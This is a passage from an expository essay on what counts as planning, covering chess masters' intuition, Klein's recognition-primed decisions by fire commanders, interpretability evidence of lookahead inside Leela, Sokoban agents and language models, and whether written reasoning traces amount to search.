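Researchers still don't know how the two processes combine. Kuperwajs and colleagues say there is no "process-level theory" of how people plan in chess, meaning one that specifies the steps a player takes to reach a move. Chunking explains why good moves come to mind, and studies of depth show how far players search on average. Neither predicts which lines a given master will examine in a given position.

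### What a one-second move shows

A grandmaster who plays a strong move after one second may still have looked ahead. In that time, a player could look ahead between five and 25 steps at the pace of the fast sequences in brain recordings from other tasks, but only one step at the pace of the slower process. Nobody has shown which of these, if either, chess players use when they move quickly.

The grandmaster might also have recalled a line of play. Gobet thinks that masters associate whole sequences of moves with patterns. He cites experiments by Saariluoma in which players could force checkmate in two ways, and masters usually chose the familiar way even though it took more moves. Someone who plays a remembered line knows where it leads, and is using a plan that they or somebody else worked out earlier.

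Or perhaps only the move came to mind, with no idea of what would follow. The grandmaster would then resemble AlphaZero's network playing without search. In de Groot's memory test, players saw a position for only a few seconds and often reported moves they had noticed in it. In one position, shown for five seconds, the grandmaster noticed the only winning move, and the master noticed the move played in the real game. De Groot says such moves, and sometimes longer continuations, occur to players spontaneously.

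A researcher can't distinguish these possibilities from a single move, but might be able to by changing the position. In the bishop sacrifice example, the researcher could give Black a knight that can defend h7. A player who only associates the pattern with the sacrifice would still sacrifice the bishop, while one who checks the line would notice the problem. A master may have learned this exception, so the researcher would need to vary less familiar details too.

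A one-second move therefore shows that a person can choose well without a long search at the time. It counts against the simulation condition only if the move was planned and the grandmaster did no fast lookahead. A defender of the constitutive claim can reply that the fast choice was skill, not planning. The other experiments give some support to the practical claim, because even grandmasters make more mistakes when they have less time to think.

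## Choosing without comparing options

A grandmaster who plays the first move that comes to mind may not have looked ahead at all. Some fire commanders look ahead but consider only one action. If they are planning, then planning doesn't require comparing options.

Decision researchers had usually assumed that people choose by comparing options. In the opening chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly describe the standard account, in which a person surveys a fixed set of options, weighs the likely consequences of each, and chooses. On this account, a commander at a burning apartment building would list options such as sending crews to the basement or the roof, evacuating the residents or calling for help, and then evaluate each against his goals. The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed fire officers to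 find out how they decide in practice.

### Interviews with fire officers

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, describe a study they carried out in 1985 and first published in 1986. They interviewed 26 officers, who had 23 years of firefighting experience on average, about 32 challenging or unusual incidents. Most were fires. Each interview took about two hours and went as follows:

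1. The officer told the whole story from beginning to end.
2. The interviewers built a timeline of the events and of what the officer knew at each stage.
3. They identified *decision points*, moments when the officer could have done something else, and asked which options he had considered and why he chose as he did. If he couldn't think of an alternative, they asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested something themselves.

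The researchers then sorted the 156 decision points by how the officer had chosen:

| How the officer chose | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation, or recalled a similar case | 127 | 81% |
| Weighed two or more options against each other | 18 | 12% |
| Devised an option for an unfamiliar situation | 11 | 7% |

Klein and colleagues expected commanders to save time by comparing only two options, a hypothesis they considered radical. It was too conservative, because commanders often compared no options at all. By the commanders' estimates, 78% of the decisions took less than a minute. Even when they weighed options, they usually based the choice on a single consideration. One commander had to send a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned, and chose a hand ladder instead of the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer.

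Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which took a week to contain. The local crews had never seen anything like it and argued over what to do. People apparently compare options when they have time and no familiar response. Outside that fire, officers compared options at only 10 of 134 decision points.

### Three variants of the model

Klein and colleagues explained their results with the *recognition-primed decision model*. An experienced officer recognises the type of situation he is in, and from that he knows what to aim for, which signs to watch, what to expect next and what people usually do in such a situation. Klein later distinguished three variants of the model.

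In the simplest case, a familiar situation brings a typical action to mind and the officer takes it. One commander was walking around a burning factory to size up the fire when he saw flames coming through a wall. He immediately ordered hoses onto that spot without finishing his walk.

In the second variant, the situation is unclear and the officer has to diagnose it first. A commander found a fire in the laundry chute of a four-storey apartment building and sent a hose to the second floor to stop the flames from above. He then saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front. He pictured how the fire must have climbed the chute to the fourth floor and spread along the hall. This explanation made the next step obvious, so he called for another crew and switched from fighting the fire to searching for residents. The events he pictured had already happened, and none of them was an action he might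 take.

In the third variant, the officer imagines carrying out an action to see whether it would work, then accepts, adjusts or drops it. The leader of a rescue squad used this method at a car crash where the driver was unconscious inside and none of the doors worked. Firefighters were shouting for the usual tool, a hydraulic device that pries metal apart.

1. The squad leader noticed that the crash had severed the supports of the roof.
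2. He had once discussed lifting a victim straight out of a car, and realised that he only had to push the roof off to do it.
3. He imagined the rescue, including the angle at which to move the driver, how to turn him, and where to put a sled to support his back.
4. The imagined rescue worked, so he went through it at least once more.
5. He ordered the crew to carry it out, and it succeeded.

Before he started, the squad leader mentally went through several of his actions in order and predicted their results. The hydraulic device was an obvious alternative, but according to the account, he considered only whether lifting the driver out would work, not whether it would work better than the device.

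| Variant | Prediction | Simulation of own actions | Comparison of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar situation | Yes, as expectations | No | No |
| Unclear situation | Yes, as expectations | Not while diagnosing | No |
| One action run forward | Yes | Yes | Only if the first action fails |

It is therefore a mistake to cite fire commanders as experts who simply act without looking ahead. They do this in the first variant, but in the third they imagine an action before taking it. The study doesn't show how common the third variant is, because its categories don't separate these officers from those who acted at once. Klein and colleagues do say that in most cases the officer immediately recognised what to do and did it.

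### Whether one option at a time is a search

Defenders of the lookahead requirement can reply that dropping one action and trying the next is itself a search. The best example is another rescue, in which a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. In less than a minute, the commander considered four ways of securing her:

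| Option | What the commander thought of it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | It fastens from the front, and she was face down. Turning her would be dangerous, and fastening it from behind would strain her back. | Rejected |
| Standard strap | It has the same problem. | Rejected |
| The strap, used in a new way | He couldn't think of a method simple enough to explain to the crew. | Rejected |
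| A ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders | It fastens easily from behind and has one buckle. | Accepted |

This is a search of the generate-and-test kind. It resembles what Herbert Simon called *satisficing*, which means examining options until one is good enough and taking it without checking for a better one. Someone selling a house satisfices by accepting the first offer above a fixed price.

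Klein and colleagues say their model is consistent with satisficing, but that Simon didn't explain how people find a workable option without generating all the possible ones. They answer that experience brings promising options to mind first. Suppose one in five of a large number of possible actions would work. A commander who tried them at random would consider five on average before finding one. If experience raises each suggestion's chance of working to four in five, the average falls to 1.25, and the first suggestion is usually enough. The commander can also repair an action that nearly works, whereas a house seller with a fixed price can only accept or refuse an offer.

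So the defender is right that trying actions one at a time is a search. But under the lookahead requirement, a planner must also choose by comparing where its options lead. The commander on the overpass checked each method against what the rescue needed but never compared the methods with each other.

The comparison condition alone is weaker, since it only requires evaluating more than one candidate. The commander on the overpass did this. The squad leader at the crashed car stopped after one candidate, but only because his first idea passed the test. As with the dishes of CHEF, the program that adapts recipes, the condition would count only one of the two as planning, even though both used the same procedure.

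A defender could require only that the person would have considered another option if the first had failed. The squad leader probably meets this requirement, since the hydraulic device was available. But he could meet it without comparing any options, so a defender who adopts it gives up the claim that comparison is part of the process of planning.

### What the interviews could have missed

The officers were describing decisions from memory, and 13 of the 32 incidents had happened more than a year earlier. Psychologists have found that people often give wrong explanations of their own choices. Klein and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking officers what they saw, heard and thought at particular moments, and not simply why they acted. This helps with false explanations, but the interviews still can't show whether an officer never thought of an option or considered it for half a second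 and then forgot it.

The 81% also depends on what the interviewers counted as a decision. Klein and colleagues admit that identifying decision points was largely inference, and that officers rarely saw themselves as choosing among alternatives. If interviewers count every moment when a novice might have done something else, most of those moments will involve no comparison. Klein and colleagues say that officers identified more than one option at only 28 points and compared options at 16 of these (their table has 18). Those 16 are about 10% of all the decision points, but 57% of the points where an officer had an alternative in mind.

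They also did not formally measure whether different people would classify the same decision the same way. Their time estimates cover only the choice of an action, not the time an officer spent understanding the situation, when he may have been thinking about what to do.

The study's main result is more credible because the researchers expected to find comparisons and asked about them first, looking for other descriptions only when officers couldn't provide any. They also chose difficult incidents, which should have produced more deliberation than ordinary ones. The interviews are good evidence that officers often decide without any deliberate comparison they can remember, but much weaker evidence that no comparison took place. Klein and colleagues present the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm support for the model.

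### Whether the first idea is a good one

According to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* on Gary Klein's website, the model's most critical claim is that people can use experience to make the first option they consider a plausible one. Chess is a convenient test because experts can rate every move. Klein, Wolf and colleagues rated the moves that players thought of and concluded that skilled players tend to think of good moves first, rather than generating moves at random (*Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, 1995).

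Later experiments suggest that this depends on the players' skill. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* used a similar rating scale with 34 players. Among the ten masters, all rated at least 2400, the first move was reliably better than the second and third. Weaker players showed no such pattern, though many listed too few moves for a good test. Four more minutes of thinking improved the weaker players' choices but not the masters'.

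Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, gave the same four positions to 92 players, most of them well below master level. The first moves the players thought of were not reliably better than their later ones, and they kept the first move as their final choice only 37% of the time. Players at that level have good reason to consider alternatives.

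These experiments support the claim that experience improves the order in which options come to mind. They can't show that masters normally consider only one move, because the researchers asked players to list several. In the 2022 experiment, masters listed slightly more moves than the other players, although the difference could be due to chance. The players also had 15 seconds to find a first move, enough time for some search.

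### When recognition can be trusted

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his experiments on errors in intuitive judgement, spent several years working with Klein on when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. They expected to disagree, but mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopt Simon's view that intuition is recognition, and give two conditions for relying on it:

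- The environment has to be regular enough to provide *valid cues*, signs that are reliably related to what happens next or to the results of possible actions.
- The person needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

A burning building usually gives some warning before it collapses, and experienced commanders have seen many fires. Nurses in newborn intensive care units can detect dangerous infections before blood tests do, though they may be unable to say how. In contrast, Kahneman and Klein think that nobody can reliably predict the price of an individual stock or long-term political events, however much experience they have. An environment can also teach the wrong lesson. They describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often felt sure that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he examined patients' tongues without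 washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself.

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions. Confidence is a poor guide to whether a person meets those conditions, because skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same.

The conditions also matter when a person simulates an action before taking it, since the simulation is only as good as the person's knowledge. On the overpass, the ladder belt was the wrong choice because it was made to fit sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and the woman was slender and limp. She slipped through it and fell, and a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists, which he hadn't thought of because firefighters no longer regarded rope as a main rescue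 tool. Comparing the harness, the strap and the belt more carefully wouldn't have helped him think of the rope, though a longer search for options might have.

An irregular environment undermines lookahead as well as recognition. If nobody can tell what a stock will do, imagining and comparing several futures for it won't help much. Kahneman and Klein report that simple statistical formulas, which don't simulate anything, often beat professionals where the cues are weak, mainly because they use the same cues in the same way every time.

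Lookahead has a clearer advantage when the environment is regular but the person lacks practice. Someone who has just learned the rules of a board game can work out the results of a move but has few patterns to recognise. The crews at the pumping station had no familiar response and little idea of what their options would lead to, and they debated the options for days without making progress. They finally brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and immediately saw what to do.

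## Lookahead inside a neural network's forward pass

Neural networks are easier to examine than fire commanders because researchers can record every number a network computes, change some of them, and rerun it. This makes networks well suited to testing the explicitness condition, which requires that an observer can identify the future states and candidate actions as separate items.

A network turns its input into an output in a *forward pass*, a single run through a fixed series of steps called *layers*. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. No separate program lists the possible actions or builds a search tree, so any lookahead has to happen in the activations.

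### Strong chess in a single pass

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to reproduce the judgements of the chess program Stockfish, and reported grandmaster-level play without a search program. In effect the network still looked one move ahead, because it judged each legal move in a separate run, about 20 in a typical position. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and Chalmers built a network that needs only one run. It gives every legal move a probability and plays the most likely one. They estimated its rating at 2347, compared with 2299 for the DeepMind network, which uses about 30 times as much computation per move. AlphaZero's network has a rating of 1620 when it also plays its most likely move.

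A little search still helps the newer network. When Monroe and Chalmers had it evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move leading to the best one, its rating rose to 2385 and its failure rate on a set of chess puzzles fell from 6.5% to 2.4%.

Monroe and Chalmers work on networks for Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela normally combines its network with a search, but researchers often study the network alone. Estimates of the network's strength vary. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the version researchers have studied most has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek measured its rating on the same site at between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time limit. They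 had the network choose its first five moves partly at random, which may explain some of the gap.

These networks learned from search. Stockfish's judgements come from searching, and Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, learns to imitate the moves a search chooses. But most positions the networks face in a game are new.

### Reading and changing activations

Leela's network is a *transformer*, the design that language models also use. It keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates all the lists in each of its 15 layers. At the end, it scores a move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the lists for those moves' squares.

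One of their methods was *activation patching*, which measures how much the output depends on a particular part of the network. In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose a change that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a smaller, weaker network, so that it would matter to lookahead more than to simple rules of thumb.
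2. They ran Leela on the changed board and saved the activations.
3. They ran Leela on the original board, but overwrote the numbers for one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. They measured how far the probability of the correct move fell, and repeated this for every square and layer.

In the early layers, the square where the researchers had changed the board mattered most. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook would land two turns later, and in the last layers it was g6, where the knight lands. Across all the puzzles, patching the square where this later move lands in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the unrelated squares was equivalent to cutting it only to 37%.

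Patching shows that the network stores important information at a square, but not what that information is. To find out, the researchers used *probing*, which means training a small classifier to predict a fact from the activations. Their probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. A probe alone can't show that a network uses the information the probe finds, so the patching evidence is needed too.

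Jenner and colleagues also found that one of the network's *attention heads*, which copy information between squares, often copied the information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. They set a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million that control copying throughout the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the correct move's probability by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%.

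Jenner and colleagues found this lookahead in positions they had selected for it. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece there. The results were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

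### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. The fifth move's square affected the output in most types of puzzle. A probe could predict the seventh move only slightly better than chance, so that move seems to be close to the limit of the network's lookahead. The head Jenner and colleagues had found also carried information back from these later moves. It responded to certain patterns of squares wherever they came in the sequence, so the network seems to have learned a mechanism it can reuse at different depths.

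Jenner and colleagues hadn't tested whether Leela compares different lines of play. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. When he patched the square of the follow-up move in one line, Leela often became more likely to start the other line.

This result is partly automatic, because the probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the other. But the experiment also shows that the activations contain follow-ups for both lines at once, and that each follow-up supports its own first move. A search program that passes values back up a tree also chooses between scores that depend on later moves. The experiment is therefore evidence that the network compares the two lines, although it covers few puzzles, all of which Cruz chose because the network was undecided.

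Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke its activations down into *features*, components that each respond to something specific, such as the squares that an enemy rook defends. For each of the two likeliest moves in a position, they picked the 100 features that most affected its probability. The two sets shared about 13 features on average, but only about three when the network strongly preferred one move. So the network appears to score different moves largely in parallel.

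One of their examples shows how unreliable this can be. White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. A program that tried each legal move and looked for checkmate would have found it in either position. The network does take some consequences into account, though. When the researchers altered its activations as if a black rook defended h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%.

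### Solutions that the network finds but doesn't play

Sandmann and colleagues tested the use condition by working out which move Leela would play if it stopped after each layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and fed the activations into the part of the network that scores moves. In a tournament between these partial networks, the rating rose from about 1000 after layer 5 to 1117 after layer 11, then jumped to 1670 one layer before the end and 2268 for the full network.

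In other puzzles, a middle layer preferred the winning move, but the full network played something else. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They used the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, except that the network had to have forgotten the solution, and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that it solved. They included a puzzle only if the full network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been made, so it could follow the winning line after the first move.

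The researchers then repeated the lookahead tests on the forgotten puzzles, with much the same results. The lookahead still worked on these puzzles, but something else overrode it. The square of the later move still mattered in the middle layers, and probes read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Setting the same single number to zero still had a large effect in more than 10% of cases.

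The overruled moves were usually aggressive. In 87.3% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they *steered* the network one layer before the end, adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

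This is good evidence that a preference for safety is involved, and steering in random directions helped far less. But with the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved in a general collection. Chess puzzles tend to reward attack, so steering may have recovered some solutions by making the network more aggressive, regardless of why it had dropped the right move. Across the general collection, the network solved 519 more puzzles with steering and failed 129 that it had solved before.

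The training target doesn't explain the failures either. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, it devoted 93.1% of its effort to the correct move on average. They also gave the network the positions after the correct move and after the move it had chosen, and it rated the first as better for the player in 97.0% of cases.

The use condition is more reasonable if it requires the results of lookahead to affect the choice and often decide it, rather than to settle every choice. Under the stricter version, Leela plans when it solves a puzzle but not when it forgets one, even though the same mechanism operates in both cases. A human player who works out a winning sacrifice, loses their nerve and makes a safe move has surely still planned the sacrifice. Leela meets the weaker version in these puzzles, but finding lookahead inside a network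 isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

### The thinking-time test

Leela's network always does the same amount of computation per move. The agent in *An investigation of model-free planning* can keep computing while it stands still, because it has a memory that it updates several times before each move and carries over to the next.

The main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. The player can't pull, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of new levels with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. An agent that used a built-in model to simulate 15 steps ahead solved 84% after the same amount of training. The two agents also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that simulating is a handicap.

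The 2019 researchers tested whether the agent benefited from more time by making it stand still for a few steps at the start of each level, and it solved considerably more levels. Bush and colleagues found the same effect on harder levels, with up to five steps of waiting.

The test doesn't prove that the agent plans, because extra time could also help an agent that needs several steps to take in the layout. Evidence from inside the network makes planning a more likely explanation. Bush and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, how the agent would next step onto it and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a plan for the level. When the researchers altered the activations to contain a different plan, the agent tended to follow it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024)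 found that the plan decoded by a probe is inaccurate at first and quickly improves as the agent waits. Waiting also helped the agent avoid placing its first box where it would block the others.

The levels in which extra thinking time helped the agent weren't the ones in which the standard search algorithm A* had to examine more states. Bush and colleagues compare the agent's method to a search that works from both ends, with pieces of the plan growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals until they meet. This is closer to partial-order planning than to stepping through future moves in order.

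Failing the thinking-time test is weak evidence that a system doesn't plan. The robot that searched overnight doesn't do better with more time in the morning, and the test can't be applied to a network that always does a fixed amount of computation, such as Leela's.

### Words chosen in advance

Each forward pass of a language model yields only the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, can nevertheless consider possible rhymes before it starts writing a line of a poem. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it could add a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". They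 could also make it end the line with a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green".

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this into a test with two criteria. First, at an early point in the text, some component of the network must promote a particular later token. Second, suppressing that component at that point must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. If the component only has an effect just before the later token, the model counts as improvising.

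The researchers gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, which answered with a line ending in "habit". No component of the network met both criteria for planning, so the model had improvised the rhyme. On short programming tasks, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one token to the next. In one task, it had to write a function that arranges digits into the largest possible number. Before it wrote "digits", a component was already promoting the word after it, "sort". When the researchers suppressed this component, the model began a different program, which failed its tests.

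Another of their examples is less convincing. The model wrote a correct formula for tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The researchers traced its plan to use a "2" in the formula to a component in the first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. A language model's activations depend only on the text so far, and the instructions presumably named the tetrahedral numbers after "find". If so, the component was active before the model had any information about which formula it would need. Suppressing a component may change the later output even if the component isn't a plan.

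In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used simpler methods on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model toward a rhyme, they averaged its activations at the end of lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to its activations at the end of a new first line. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with one ending in "sing". After steering, its second line ended with "bathed in a golden light" instead. Steering usually produced the intended rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering, except in a few of the weakest models.

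In most models, this worked well only at the last word of the first line, the word the second line has to rhyme with. The change might have made the network treat that word as if it had a different sound, and then even a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would choose the new one. The words in the middle of the second line give better evidence of lookahead. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete the second line. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line already favoured that rhyme.

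Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal, even in models smaller than Gemma-2-2B. They tested whether the network carried a rhyme sound forward, whereas Nainani and colleagues looked for a component that represented a specific later word. The two studies may still be compatible, because a model could prepare for a sound without having chosen the word.

A planned rhyme is more like a goal than a future state, because it specifies where the line should end but not the steps to get there. An observer can identify features for two candidate goals, "rabbit" and "habit", but Lindsey's experiments don't show that the model worked out a line for each and chose the better one.

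### How many hidden steps

The depth of this hidden planning is easier to measure in a task with no shortcuts. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a map in which several equally long branches lead away from a starting point. Suppose the branches are A–B–C, D–E–F and G–H–I, and the target is F. The model has to name D, the first point on the right branch, without writing anything down first. It receives the connections in no helpful order, so it has to follow them from one end to the other.

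| System | Longest branches on which it beat guessing |
|---|---|
| Small transformer that learned only this task | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after extra training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best models with extra training, tested on longer branches than they trained on | 8 |

Xu and colleagues count a depth as reached if a model does better than guessing by a margin that chance would produce about once in 100,000 tries, so a model can still make many mistakes at a depth it has reached. They couldn't give GPT-5.4 extra training, so the depth they report for it is a minimum.

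The limit seems to come more from learning the method than from carrying it out. Models trained only on branches of six, seven or eight points never did better than guessing, but models trained on branches of five could later handle eight. A model trained only on whether its final answer is right gets no useful signal until it happens to do every step correctly. In earlier work, small transformers trained on a mix of short and long problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead.

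The small transformer's attention suggests that it works backwards from the target to the start. Each layer can follow the path a little further, so the number of layers limits how far a single forward pass can go. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a system that takes constant time over each token can't be reasoning in a principled way. The experiments support a narrower claim, that one pass can do real planning but only to a limited depth. A model that writes out its steps doesn't have this fixed limit, and models given extra training to do so solved branches of 20.

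### From future moves to future states

A probe can decode a future move, the rook to h4, from Leela's activations. To simulate, though, the network would have to represent a future state, which here is the board after the knight, pawn and rook had moved. None of these chess studies decoded such a board from the activations.

The closest evidence involves attention heads that follow the way a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from carrying information away from the square where the player's next piece would land. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the effect was at least as large as cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%. The network therefore uses information about part of a future state, such as what a rook would attack from h4.

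Other results are harder to explain as simulation. To step through the game, Leela would need the opponent's reply to work out the position after it, but patching the square of the reply has little effect of its own. Cruz's probes suggest that the network has some information about replies, so it may use them in a way that patching misses. Information in Leela also moves from the later move to the earlier one, and the small transformer and the Sokoban agent work at least partly backwards from the goal. These networks appear to link actions to one another and to their effects, much as partial-order planners do. If planning requires only using predictions to organise actions in advance, there is a strong case that the Sokoban agent plans and a reasonable case that Leela does. If it requires stepping forward through states, nobody has shown that either of them plans.

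The evidence from Leela is weaker because its future moves could be part of a remembered pattern, as when a chess master recalls a whole combination. Cruz says he can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules. If the network relied on remembered combinations, its activations would still indicate a follow-up that the new rules had made useless.

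These studies also show a problem with making explicitness a condition for planning. Researchers can read Leela's future moves because they already know the best line and where to look. Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that Leela fails, since any lookahead along another line would be hard for them to find. A probe may find nothing because researchers tested for the wrong thing. Explicitness therefore depends partly on the observer's tools, so it is a useful requirement for evidence of planning but a poor one for planning itself.

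There is better evidence for the comparison condition. Leela scores several moves in parallel, and Cruz's two-line puzzles suggest that these scores depend partly on what would follow each move. The Sokoban agent's partial plans are weaker evidence, because routes for different boxes are parts of the same plan rather than alternatives. In the language models, the best evidence is that two possible rhymes are represented at the end of a line. Only Leela has shown signs of comparing where its options lead, and it still assigned less than a third of its probability to a move that gave immediate checkmate.

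## Whether written reasoning with backtracking is search

Language models can follow longer chains of steps if they write the steps down first, and since 2024 AI companies have trained them to do this at length. The text a model writes before its answer is its *reasoning trace*. Traces often look like search. The model proposes a move, follows it for a while, writes that it doesn't work, and goes back to try another. If this is search, it meets the explicitness condition better than anything inside a network, because the options and their consequences are written out. But models learn from a lot of text in which people think through problems, so a model could imitate the style without searching.

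### Four tests for a trace

A trace is a search that guides the model's choice if it passes four tests:

- *Branching*: the trace takes up more than one option, and after dropping one it returns to an earlier point and continues from there.
- *State tracking*: the situations in the trace are the ones the moves would really produce.
- *Value backup*: what the model finds further along a line changes how it rates the first move.
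- *Dependence*: the answer depends on what is in the trace, so changing the trace can change the answer.

The number game Countdown gives a small example. The player combines some numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) includes a written search for 10 from the numbers 2, 3 and 5:

1. Multiply 2 by 5 to get 10, which leaves 3 and 10. Adding them gives 13 and subtracting gives 7, so both miss.
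2. Go back to the start. Multiply 2 by 3 to get 6, which leaves 5 and 6. These give 11 and 1, so both miss.
3. Go back again. Add 2 and 3 to get 5, which leaves 5 and 5. Adding them gives 10.

The trace branches and backtracks, and its arithmetic is correct. It also passes values back in a simple way, by dropping 2 × 5 after every continuation fails. In Countdown, a line either hits the target or misses. Most games also have outcomes in between, and in those games a model can write out a line and then fail to use the result.

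Suppose a player is choosing between two moves, and higher scores are better for the player.

| Move | Score of the board right after the move | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | −10 |
| b | 2 | 1 |

A *myopic* chooser uses the first score and plays a, while one that backs up values uses the second and plays b. Both could write the same trace, including the reply that ruins a, so a reader can tell them apart by their choices but not by how far ahead the trace looks.

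### Models trained on written search

A model can learn to write out searches by training on them. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) turned the searches of simple Countdown solvers into text, including the mistakes and backtracking, and trained a model from scratch on that text. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the training set had 500,000 examples, only 57% of which ended in a correct solution. The model's accuracy was still 25% higher than that of models trained only on the best path to each solution. After further training, it solved 36% of the problems it had previously failed, including some that none of the original solvers could solve.

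*Beyond A\** (2024) describes Searchformer, a model that researchers at Meta trained on text recording each state that the search algorithm A\* added to its search tree or removed from it. Searchformer found a shortest solution to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles. It did much better than models that learned to write the plan directly, although it was five to ten times smaller and had a tenth of the training data. It also used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A\* program it had learned from. In July 2026, *Search, Fail, Recover* described a similar method for teaching models to recover from mistakes, using 9,132 blocks-world problems that the planner FF had solved.

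These results strongly suggest that a language model can learn to search in writing. Gandhi's model solved problems that the solvers couldn't, so it can't simply have copied them. But both comparisons measure only final answers, so they show that training on written searches helps, not that the model gets its answer from the search it writes.

### Whether a trace has to make sense

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue against reading traces as a record of thought. Training usually rewards a model only for its final answer, so nothing pushes the text before the answer towards being correct. They trained models on mazes, giving the trace of the A* search algorithm and the path for each one. Because the traces followed a fixed format, the researchers could check whether a new trace was a valid run of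 A* that led to the model's path. Valid traces and correct paths were only loosely correlated, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

They then trained other models with each maze paired with the trace of a different maze. These models found correct paths at least about as often. Accuracy fell only when some training mazes had the right trace and others the wrong one. The researchers suggest that models benefit from any consistent pattern to fit, whether or not it is meaningful. Dualformer provides similar evidence, since training it on A* traces with steps removed arbitrarily improved its accuracy.

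The length of a trace can also be misleading. A model trained on complicated mazes failed on a grid with no walls, where A* needs almost no search, and often wrote extremely long traces before failing. Kambhampati and colleagues also criticise the claim that Searchformer's shorter traces make it an improvement on A*, since A* is provably optimal. Searchformer may do part of its computation inside the network without writing it out.

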